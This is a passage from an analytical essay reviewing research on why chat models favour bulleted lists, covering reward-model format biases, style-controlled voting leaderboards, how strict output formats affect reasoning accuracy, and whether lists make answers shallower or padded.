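skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

N is the number of pairs. For each pair, mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and hᵢ records the human majority's preference in the same way. A high skew isn't an error if people share it. Suppose a model and the human majority each prefer the structured version in 90 of 100 pairs. The model's miscalibration is 0% if both make the same ten exceptions and 20% if their exceptions don't overlap.

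Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often, so the high rate is not in itself evidence of a severe format bias. The models' miscalibration was lowest for structure among the five features, at about 15% in one part of the paper and 12.6% in another.

When GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. So if longer answers win votes elsewhere, it is probably because they contain more, not because people like extra words.

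The human majority for structure also hides some disagreement. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. The average score for structure was 80.7%, so only about 42% of the verdicts were unanimous. If each judge picked the structured version 74% of the time, that many verdicts would be unanimous, and the structured version would win 83% of the majorities. Taking the majority of three judges therefore makes a preference look stronger than it is in any one person.

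This experiment tests structure in general, since a "more structured" answer can gain headings and bold text as well as a list. In the appendix, the instruction for turning structured answers back into plain ones is a copy of the instruction for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix rather than in the experiment, because people and models would be unlikely to have agreed so well on the structured version if both versions had kept their structure.

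### A preference for vagueness

The vagueness test comes closest to measuring a preference for generic content. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to cover many aspects of the topic in little detail. It then wrote a specific version of about the same length that went deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question. Judges therefore chose between breadth and depth, as they would between the café list and a reply that develops one point.

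The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of these comparisons, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, they disagreed in 39.4% of comparisons, so their good agreement on structure was an exception.

One question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer is in prose and explains what newer language models made possible. The vague one has eight headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", each followed by a broad remark, and closes with a summary. It looks much like the nursing answer. The human judges preferred the specific answer, while the reward models preferred the vague one.

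In this example, the vague version is also the one in list form, so the models' apparent preference for vagueness could partly be a preference for structure. The human verdict is easier to interpret because people usually preferred structure when the content stayed the same, but here the human judges rejected a structured answer with thin content.

Those judges were three of the paper's own authors, because most of the questions were about research in natural language processing and needed expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about and could tell when an answer was superficial. A person who asks about nursing because they know little about it may not notice. In the café calculation, the broad reply did better because a reply that developed one point would usually miss the owner's main concern. The specific answers in this test were much less likely to miss, since GPT-4o chose the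 aspect that best fitted the question.

### Who chose the structured answers

To trace the source of the reward models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the models' training data, a public collection from the company Skywork AI. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes these as human choices, but most of the labels came from other models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the source of all 81,973 pairs in the collection.

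| Set of pairs | Number | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People who rated the answers |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People who labelled harmful requests and refusals |

In the WildGuardMix pairs, the preferred answer refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one, so those labels don't reflect anyone's opinion of the layout. That leaves HelpSteer2 as the only set in which people rated the quality of answers. If the sample had the same mix as the whole collection, about 220 of its 2,500 pairs came from HelpSteer2, and in many of those both answers or neither would have been structured. The 65.5% is therefore poor evidence of what people prefer.

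It is better evidence of how lists can win without a preference for list formatting. ArmoRM, which labelled nearly three quarters of the collection, showed almost no overall preference for lists in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, but a very strong one for bold text. So the structured answers probably won because of bold text or better content. About half of the pairs ArmoRM labelled were maths problems, and under 8% were requests for advice. For many of the maths problems, the structured answer may simply have been a solution with clearly separated steps.

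### Retraining the reward models

The researchers then tried to correct the biases with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the new pairs trained the reward model to prefer, say, a specific answer to a vague one. They used 1,000 such pairs for vagueness. For structure they used 750, plus 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

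| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Retraining worked best for vagueness, where the models had disagreed most with people. For structure, the models already agreed with people, so retraining them to favor it less tended to reduce that agreement. Miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

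A weakness of the new pairs is that GPT-4o added the feature to an answer that had already lost, so the reward model could often rank the pair correctly just because that answer's content was worse. Even so, the results suggest that developers can train a reward model against vagueness without training it against lists. The researchers combined corrections for length, jargon and vagueness, but not structure, in one model, which preferred the vague version 38.5% of the time, down from about 61%. They didn't train a chat model with it, so it's unknown whether that would make answers less generic.

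### Adjusting votes for style

Websites like Chatbot Arena have collected far more human judgements than any rewriting experiment, but the answers in each vote differ in many ways at once. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran the site, began to estimate how much formatting and length contribute to votes. The method, called *style control*, extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

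β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as the number of list items, and γ_f is the weight that best fits the votes. Ranking models by β alone gives a leaderboard that adjusts for style.

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the weight for lists was 0.111 when the formula included only lists, headings and bold text. When the formula also included length, the weight fell to 0.031, while length had a weight of 0.249. Most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, or for whatever longer answers contained. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and said it looked forward to running randomised trials. Arena gave the same warning when it later extended the method to the sentiment of answers.

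### The French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of features on Compar:IA, the French government's site. Their main analysis covers 137,113 votes between 116 models and counts only the text a voter could see when voting. The next table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which they could measure everything.

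| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Raising the odds by 16.8% would turn an even contest into a win rate of 53.9%. An increase of 6.6% would give 51.6%, and 1.7% would give 50.4%. So the association between list items and votes was modest even before adjustment, and most of it disappeared when the formula included other features.

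Vocabulary variety had the largest positive association with voter preference in the full analysis. The measure is the share of different words in each run of 50 words, and it is almost unrelated to answer length. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that it may partly capture topic-specific terms. If so, voters were favouring answers with more specific content, which would put generic answers at a disadvantage.

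The result for lists also varied with the models and the task. Among the lowest-rated models, one standard deviation more list items went with 13.8% higher odds of winning, but among the highest-rated ones it went with 5.4% lower odds. For requests for an explanation, it went with 14.4% higher odds. For requests for advice, which include questions like the nursing one, it went with 1.6% lower odds, too small a difference to tell from zero, while more bold text went with 38.9% higher odds. These breakdowns are exploratory because they adjust only for formatting and the tasks were sorted using unvalidated keywords. Still, they suggest that bold lead-ins may do more than numerals to win votes for an answer like the nursing one.

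Qiu and colleagues found that two models usually agree on whether to answer a question with a list. If the French site is similar, most of these votes were probably between an answer with more list items and one with fewer, rather than between a list and prose. Voters could be indifferent between eight bullets and twelve and still prefer either to a paragraph of prose.

### Bullets against paragraphs

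Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, come closer to that comparison. They trained a small neural network to represent the difference between two answers as a handful of features, and had a chat model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how each feature related to people's choices, holding the difference in length constant. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

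In Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between answers from a single model, answers that used paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 percentage points lower. In votes from Chatbot Arena, answers with heavy Markdown formatting had a win rate 19 points higher. So a preference for lists, or for something closely tied to them, can remain after adjusting for length.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1.7% from France, partly because the analyses differ in two ways. The French analysis adjusts for bold text, headings and vocabulary as well as length, whereas Movva and colleagues adjust only for length, so the bulleted answers in Community Alignment could have won because of their bold text or their content. The French figure also measures the effect of a difference in the number of list items, while the 48 points are for bullets compared with paragraphs.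 The true effect of list form on votes could be well below 48 points and still be much larger than the French figure suggests.

One participant in Community Alignment said they voted for a plan for a cycling trip through California because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". A defender of lists would expect this reason, and a route with numbered stops is well suited to a list.

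Participants differed more over paragraphs versus bullets than over any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Training a model on the pooled votes would favor the tastes of the other 82%, and the people who complain about bullets on forums may belong to the minority. Learning a person's taste in formatting from up to 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of their later choices, so a chat model could in principle adapt to it.

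The same votes suggest that ordinary people share some of the experts' dislike of vagueness. In Community Alignment, the win rate was 36 points higher for direct, on-topic answers and 17 points higher for answers that emphasised practical steps over abstract advice about mindset. Saying that the answer depended on the person's circumstances changed the win rate by only one point. So the nursing answer's last line, which says that the right choice depends on the asker's goals, would probably have little effect on its votes.

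### What an adjustment can remove

Style control treats formatting as separate from quality, but the two may go together for good reasons. Suppose the parent at the airport gets one answer that lists the passport and the birth certificate, and another that also lists the other parent's letter of consent. The parent prefers the second because the letter is essential. The formula has no term for completeness, so it may attribute the vote to the extra list item or the extra words. The adjustment would then lower the score of the model that gave the better answer.

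These weights can be misleading. On a third voting site, users tended to prefer answers that were longer, had more formatting and took more time to load, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Few people like waiting, but Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the analysis leaves out some other cause. For example, slower models may write better answers in ways the formula doesn't measure. The same could be true of models that use more lists.

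Adjusting for length can also hide a real effect of lists. If writing in list form leads a model to cover more topics, and people like the extra topics, then part of the preference for lists comes through the added length. Holding length constant removes that part of the effect. The right estimate depends on whether the question is about list formatting alone or about everything that changes when a model writes a list.

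In other cases the adjustment seems fair. Two OpenAI models on Scale AI's site, o3 and o4-mini, often sent plain text because of how their APIs worked, and they tended to rank low. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Missing Markdown has little to do with how well a model has answered, so there is a good case for removing its effect.

If formatting only misled voters, rankings adjusted for it should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks of ability in areas such as science, maths and programming. Across the 38 models they could match to the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 for the ranking adjusted for length and language as well. Adjusting for formatting lowered the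 correlation on all seven benchmarks, though never by enough to rule out chance.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The Epoch comparison doesn't include GPT-5.3, so it can't confirm that the model's rise was a correction, as its good reputation might suggest. The benchmarks also test ability on hard problems with definite answers, and a model could do well on them and still give poor advice about nursing. The benchmark results don't show that voters are right to like formatting, but they do mean that nobody can assume an adjusted ranking is more accurate. For that reason, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

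### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether people prefer list marks themselves, rather than what comes with them, a study needs two versions of an answer that differ only in those marks. For the nursing question, both versions would contain the same sentences in the same order, with the same phrases in bold, but one would put the five points on numbered lines and the other would put them in paragraphs. Testing list-form organisation would require a third version that relates the points to each other, with enough words cut elsewhere to keep the length equal.

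Votes alone can't show whether the version people like also helps them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that the plan people prefer can differ from the one that helps them more. They had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, people saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help more. The researchers then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they answered correctly and how long they took.

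The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen. Six reward models did little better, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. Features such as the number of steps and the overlap with the question's wording helped predict which plan people would prefer, but were much less useful for predicting which would help. For one maths question, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step.

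All these plans were sequences of steps, so the study doesn't compare lists with prose, but its design would suit that comparison. People would see a list and a prose version of the same answer, vote, and then receive one at random to use. Researchers could check whether the parent packed every document, or ask the would-be nurse a month later whether they had found out about the fees and tried a night shift.

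If people voted for the list and also did better with it, the reader-service view would be right about that kind of question, and it would make sense for training to reward lists there. If they voted for the list but did no better with it, preference training would be reinforcing a preference that doesn't help them. If they had no preference once content, length and bold text were equal, then answers with lists would have been winning because of those other features. The results could well differ between questions about packing for a flight and questions about changing careers, so the experiment would need both kinds.

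The voting half would cost an existing site little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 53.9%, which corresponds to the unadjusted French figure, researchers would need about 1,300 votes. Detecting 51.6% would take about 7,700, a small fraction of the votes Compar:IA has already collected. Measuring usefulness costs more per answer because people have to act on what they read, but Balepur and colleagues recorded 4,388 attempts to follow a plan for about $4,000.

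## Does the list form make answers shallower or less accurate?

The list form could make the nursing answer worse in three ways. Having to fill five slots could disrupt the model's reasoning as it writes. The model could add a false or irrelevant point to make the list look complete. The answer could also be thinner and more predictable, covering five standard topics where a paragraph might have developed one or two less obvious ones.

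Few experiments test whether bullets make answers shallower or less accurate. Most experiments on answer format compare ordinary text with formats meant for software, especially JSON, in which each part of an answer goes into a labelled field, as in {"reasoning": "...", "answer": "460"}. JSON is much stricter than a bulleted list, because one missing quotation mark can make it unreadable to software, while a bullet needs only a hyphen and a space. The JSON results show what can go wrong when a model has to fit its answer to a format, but bullets probably do less harm.

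### Reasoning under a strict format

A language model writes one token at a time and can use everything it has already written. If it writes out its reasoning first, the final answer can build on that reasoning. A format can therefore make the answer worse by leaving too little room for the reasoning or by putting the answer first.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large losses of this kind. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems that four models answered correctly.

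| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no set fields | JSON with set fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Asking for JSON made little difference to three of the models, but prescribing the fields made three of them much worse. In another test, the models had to join the last letters of several words. With the JSON setting on, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the answer before the reasoning, so it answered before working anything out. JSON did better on classification. The setting considerably raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy when it had to choose one of 49 diseases for a patient.

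Kurt disputed these results in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026), Kurt blamed the wording of the prompts and the way the researchers extracted the answers. Tam and colleagues' error counts partly support the second objection. On the maths problems, an ordinary parser could not read 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers, which may explain much of the collapse in its score. But the parser failed on only 0.13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers, and that model's score still fell by almost 27 points.

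The paper's example of a good answer in ordinary text is a numbered list. The problem gives Eliza's hourly rate and asks what she earns for 45 hours with overtime. GPT-3.5 Turbo solves it in six numbered steps, ending with $400 + $60 = $460. So numbering doesn't prevent sound reasoning. But these steps aren't parallel points, because the last one adds the results of the two before it.

### Later tests of reasoning

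A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer and more demanding than one that doesn't, and this alone could lower accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used three prompts to separate this effect from that of the JSON format itself. The first only told the model to think step by step. The second asked, in ordinary prose, for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach and a series of checked steps. The third asked for the same parts in JSON. The table gives the percentage of 100 hard competition maths problems that each model solved, averaged over three runs.

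| Model | Short prompt | Prose with set parts | JSON with the same parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each lost 8 or 9 points when they had to include certain required parts in a prose answer. They lost a further 28 and 19 points, respectively, when those parts had to be in JSON. The loss in prose is more relevant to chat answers, because a response template also fixes the parts of an answer without imposing a strict syntax. But the prompt for the prose version was about 15 times as long as the short prompt, so its length could have contributed to the loss.

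Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so formatting hurts performance only when a problem takes the model near the limit of that capacity. The results for Haiku fit this poorly. Haiku did almost as well as Sonnet with the short prompt, so it should have had nearly as much capacity to spare. Its loss came largely from the length limit on its answers, which cut many of them off. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation, because it lost 28 points even when Fan raised the length limit fourfold and none of its answers were cut off.

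Another experiment with Haiku 4.5 also suggests that JSON itself wasn't the main problem. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave it 500 competition maths problems and asked for JSON with only two fields, for reasoning and the answer, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Their problems were easier on average than Fan's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but an elaborate form and a tight length limit probably did more harm than the syntax.

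Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The next table averages the results for the six models with openly available weights. These six ran without hidden reasoning and without software forcing them to keep to the format.

| Requested format | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| JSON | −5.1 |
| LaTeX | −4.7 |
| XML | −4.2 |
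| Markdown | −2.9 |

XML puts labels in angle brackets around each part of an answer, and LaTeX is a notation for typesetting documents. The Markdown test required only two headings, "Reasoning" and "Answer", and no bullets. The models could also use lists in the ordinary answers used as the baseline. So the loss of about 3 points is the closest figure for the effect of chat formatting, but it isn't an estimate of the effect of bullets.

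Even this loss may be disappearing. Without enforcement, three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average when they had to use a format. Fan did find that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, did worse with JSON on problems from the AIME, a demanding school math competition, solving 121 of 133 compared with 128 in free text. A seven-answer difference is weak evidence, though. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

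Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, was 8.4 points more accurate on logic puzzles when it had to use JSON than when it could answer freely. When answering freely, it often began with a table and filled in the cells before working through the clues, so an early mistake led to others. With JSON, it wrote its reasoning first. A list could cause similar trouble in an answer about nursing, though none of these studies tested that. A model that opens with "Here are five key factors" has committed to five before working out whether two would be enough to answer the question.

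### Why reasoning first should help

If a format lowers accuracy by displacing a model's reasoning, a model that has already reasoned through the problem should lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues repeated their tests with hidden reasoning switched on, which let each model think at length before its visible answer. The table shows the range of average changes in accuracy across the six open models and three kinds of problem. Each figure compares formatted with free-form answers under the same reasoning setting.

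| Setting | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reasoning | −11 | +3 |
| Hidden reasoning | −3 | +8 |

Two other measurements support this explanation. In about 110,000 pairs of answers without hidden reasoning, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one 71% of the time, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often when the length stayed about the same, and more than 40% of the time when the format shortened or lengthened the answer most. The length of the hidden reasoning, by contrast, depended mainly on the problem and was about the same for formatted and free answers.

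Fan also recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason in ordinary text and then restate their solutions in JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% without JSON. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) automate this order with software that lets a model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces the format.

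A chat model that reasons before it replies should reach much the same conclusion whether or not its reply is a list. But the reply may not state that conclusion. A model could work out in its hidden reasoning that the lease decides whether the café can open in the evening, and still list permission to open fifth, with no explanation.

Lee and colleagues' results on writing tasks fit this worry. They gave models 500 open-ended tasks and asked for answers in LaTeX, and a judge model scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 100. GPT-5 nano lost 4.8 points without hidden reasoning and 7.9 with it, while Qwen3-8B lost 13.7 without it and 11.9 with it. Most of the loss remained when the LaTeX was removed before judging, so the judge wasn't just reacting to the markup. Writing in ordinary text first and converting it afterwards cut GPT-5 nano's losses to 1.5 and 1.1 points. These results concern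 LaTeX, but they suggest that the order of drafting and formatting can matter for prose even when the model uses hidden reasoning.

### False items in factual lists

An invented item is easier to detect in a factual list than in advice. *ListQA* is a benchmark of 9,045 list questions, such as which of Bruno Mars's songs earned nominations for a choreography award. Annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, and each correct answer has 3 to 10 items. An audit of 481 questions found errors in 1.7% of them.

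To score an answer, a program pairs each of the model's items with at most one item in the reference list, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall. Another model then judges whether each pair matches in meaning. If c items are correct, the model gave m items and the reference has n, the score is

F1 = 2c / (m + n)

Both missing and invented items lower this score. One question asked which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won. The reference answer lists four awards. Qwen 3.5 122B named all four but added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound, so it scored 2 × 4 / (7 + 4), or 73%.

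Without extended thinking, the best model was GPT-5.4, which averaged 36.5%. Extended thinking raised the scores of all eight models that ran both ways by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always uses extended thinking, scored 60.7%. The Gemini results date from April 2026, so the newest models may do better.

These scores are low mainly because the models didn't know the facts. When the researchers gave the models the Wikipedia page behind each question, scores rose steeply, even though the models still had to write lists.

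| Model | From memory | With the source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 75.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | 37.6% |

The source page helped too much for writing a list to be the main difficulty. Longer lists were only slightly harder, with models typically scoring 1 to 3 points lower on questions with four or more correct items than on those with exactly three.

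The benchmark can still encourage padding. The prompt specifies 3 to 10 items for every answer, which encourages a model with only two to guess a third. The scoring also rewards guesses that are usually wrong. Under the formula, adding an item raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than c / (m + n), half the current score. If the reference has four items and a model has given three, one of them correct, adding a fourth raises the expected score if it has more than a 1 in 7 chance of being correct. A person who has to act on the list might want items that are much more likely to be correct.

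However, models didn't always pad their answers. Gemma 4 31B gave fewer than three items in 29% of its answers and GPT-5.4 mini in 14%, although the prompt required at least three. So some models sometimes break the rule rather than invent an item.

A more widespread habit was adding unrequested sub-bullets. The prompt showed one layout for simple questions and another, with sub-bullets, for questions that asked for further details, and the model had to choose between them. Qwen 3 Next 80B followed the required layout 85% of the time when the question called for sub-bullets but only 8% of the time when it didn't. In the question about *All Quiet on the Western Front*, Qwen 3.5 35B repeated each award's name on a line beneath it. It also copied the placeholder label "Sub-Element" from the prompt and wrote "Germany" next to it. The model was filling in the template, and the extra lines added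 almost no information.

Numbering a list can also imply an order that the model got wrong. About 15% of the questions require an ordered answer, such as the first four winners of a prize. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.5% when order didn't count and 43.1% when it did.

*ListQA* can't show whether the same model would name fewer false awards in a sentence, because every prompt asks for a list. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested bullets directly, but only against other kinds of list. Four models extracted key phrases from scientific papers and ranked documents, giving the results as bullets, as a Python list, on separate lines or with a special separator. Bullets had the lowest average score, largely because of Mistral 7B, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 19 points across the four formats, compared with 3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and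 1 for Gemma 7B.

Those averages are uncertain. Do and colleagues could extract answers only from replies that followed the format, and they assumed that the other replies would have been right equally often. By their own test, about a third of the list results were unreliable. The models are also old and small, so bullets may have scored low because these models follow instructions less well than newer ones do.

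### When more guesses help

A list of possibilities can be more useful than one answer when the answer is uncertain. Doctors routinely list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms before they settle on a diagnosis. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) asked 15 existing models open-ended medical questions, requesting a single answer once and a ranked list once. Thirteen of the models were right more often with the list, which counted as right if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it.

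| Model | Single answer right | Right answer in the list | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.0% | 61.7% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 53.8% | 2.9 |

Some gain was to be expected, since three guesses have more chances to be right than one. A fairer question is whether writing a list made the first guess worse. Taveekitworachai and colleagues don't report how often the first item was right, but their ranking score puts limits on it. This score gives 1 for a correct first item, 1/2 for a correct second, 1/3 for a correct third and so on, and 0 if no item is correct. Let f be the share of lists with a correct first item, A the share with a correct item anywhere, and R the average ranking score. A correct item further down earns at most 1/2, so

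R ≤ f + (A − f) / 2, and therefore f ≥ 2R − A

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, R is 58.9% and A is 68.5%, so its first item was right at least 49.2% of the time, the same rate as its single answer. The list gave the reader more possibilities without making the first guess less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did slightly worse with a list. Since f can't be higher than R, its first item was right at most 46.4% of the time, compared with 48.7% for its single answer.

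The defence of lists applies better to these short lists than to the nursing answer. Each item is a competing answer to one question, and the order is informative because the most likely diagnosis comes first. The five points in the nursing answer don't compete with each other, and their order tells the reader nothing.

Some models' lists were far too long. MedGemma 4B's averaged 95 items. Qwen2.5 7B's averaged about 186 when prompted to reason step by step, and many of the items were repeats. No clinician could use a list like that, even if it included the right diagnosis.

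Taveekitworachai and colleagues also show that a model can easily learn from examples to write lists by default. They fine-tuned three copies of one model on reasoning examples that ended in a multiple-choice answer, a short answer or a ranked list. The copy trained on lists kept writing them whatever the instructions said. On questions that called for a short answer, it scored 1.2%, while the copy trained on short answers scored 46.6%. Yet 48.9% of its lists contained the right answer, so it had kept the knowledge but lost the ability to give the answer in another form. This directly supports the imitation view, though the training data were much more uniform than a commercial developer's would be.

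### Narrower choices

Accuracy can't be the test when a request has many equally good answers. Parikh asked 44 models for one-word replies to 31 requests, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", then repeated the requests with an instruction to reply in a particular format. Each model answered each request four times per format.

The measure was *surprisal*, which is higher when a reply is rarer among the other models:

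surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' replies that match)

If half the other replies are "oak", "oak" has a surprisal of 1 bit. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON, as if the typical reply matched 33% of the others instead of 29%. When models could pick any word, "serendipity" rose from 41% of replies to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

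| Requested format | Change in average surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 |
| XML | −0.23 |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Square brackets around the word | +0.13 |

Asking for structured data doesn't always narrow the choice, since YAML and CSV are also data formats and don't narrow it. Parikh mainly suspects that training models to use software tools, which usually exchange JSON or XML, has taught them to give more standard answers in those formats. There is no settled explanation for why square brackets widen the choice. Parikh tried only one wording per format, so the wording could account for some of the differences.

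The effect also varied between models. Only six models individually changed by more than chance would likely explain, and all six became more conventional. Others switched from one common answer to another. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON.

It's hard to predict from this how bullets would affect answers. Chat models have been trained heavily on bullets, so bullets might bring out the standard answer, as JSON did, or they might have no effect, like YAML. Unlike a single word, a list can also hold several choices, so someone who asks for a tree and gets a list of five will see four besides oak. But if everyone who asks about retraining gets the same five topics, the answers will vary little from person to person, even though each one covers several topics.

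### Depth

Direct evidence on depth is scarce. None of these experiments compares a model's list and prose answers to the same open question to see which is more specific or better argued. Lee and colleagues' writing scores come closest, but they measure overall quality, and the format was LaTeX.

List answers may be shallower when they leave few words for each point. The nursing answer has about 12 words per point, which leaves little room for reasons or exceptions. With twice as many, it could say how the cost of the course relates to local pay. Five paragraphs of 12 words would have the same limit, though, because it comes from covering five topics equally in a short answer.

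A longer list isn't necessarily deeper, and readers may not notice when it isn't. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. Their finding is about length rather than lists, but if extra bullets work the same way, a reader could finish a ten-point answer feeling well informed and still not know what to do. For the same reason, a study of depth can't just ask people how thorough an answer seems.

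### Separating the draft from the layout

An experiment could have one model answer each question twice, once in bullets and once in prose, then convert each draft into the other layout without changing its content. Comparing the two bulleted versions would show whether drafting as a list changes the content, because readers would see the same layout in both.

For factual questions, the researchers would count false and missing items. They would let the model decide how many items to give, since requiring a minimum can itself cause padding. For decisions like the nurse's or the café owner's, they would give the model several facts about the person asking. Raters would then count how many of those facts affect the advice and how many of its points the answer connects to each other. They would also judge whether the answer reaches a recommendation that an expert could defend. The researchers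 would need to test both kinds of question with and without hidden reasoning.

The factual half would take little time to test. If changing the form switched 10% of answers between right and wrong, about 870 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy, which is roughly the drop that Markdown headings caused in the open models. The advice would take longer to judge because raters have to read every answer closely.

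If answers drafted as lists and then converted to prose still used fewer of the asker's facts than answers drafted in prose, the list form would be making the content more generic. A developer could fix this by having the model draft in prose and add bullets afterwards. If both drafts were equally generic, changing the layout would not help the would-be nurse, and the cause would have to be what the model has learned to treat as a good answer.

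## What remains of the template when the bullets are removed

A user who is tired of lists can tell a chat model not to use bullets. Whether that helps depends on where the list comes from. It may be a surface habit: the model writes "Here are some key factors" and a "1.", and then carries on with the list it has started, much as Olmo-3-7B deliberated after an opening "Okay". A ban would block that start, and the would-be nurse might get a reply like the friend's, which relates the considerations and ends in advice. Or the model may be following a plan of five parallel points, in which case a ban would change only their layout. The reply would then look something like this invented one:

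> Retraining as a nurse is a big decision, and several things are worth weighing. Retraining costs time and money, so review your savings and explore funding options. Nursing can be deeply rewarding, so reflect on why the change appeals to you. Shift work can be demanding, and you should consider how it would affect your family. Demand for nurses is strong, so research the openings in your area. Other healthcare roles also exist, and one of them might suit you better.

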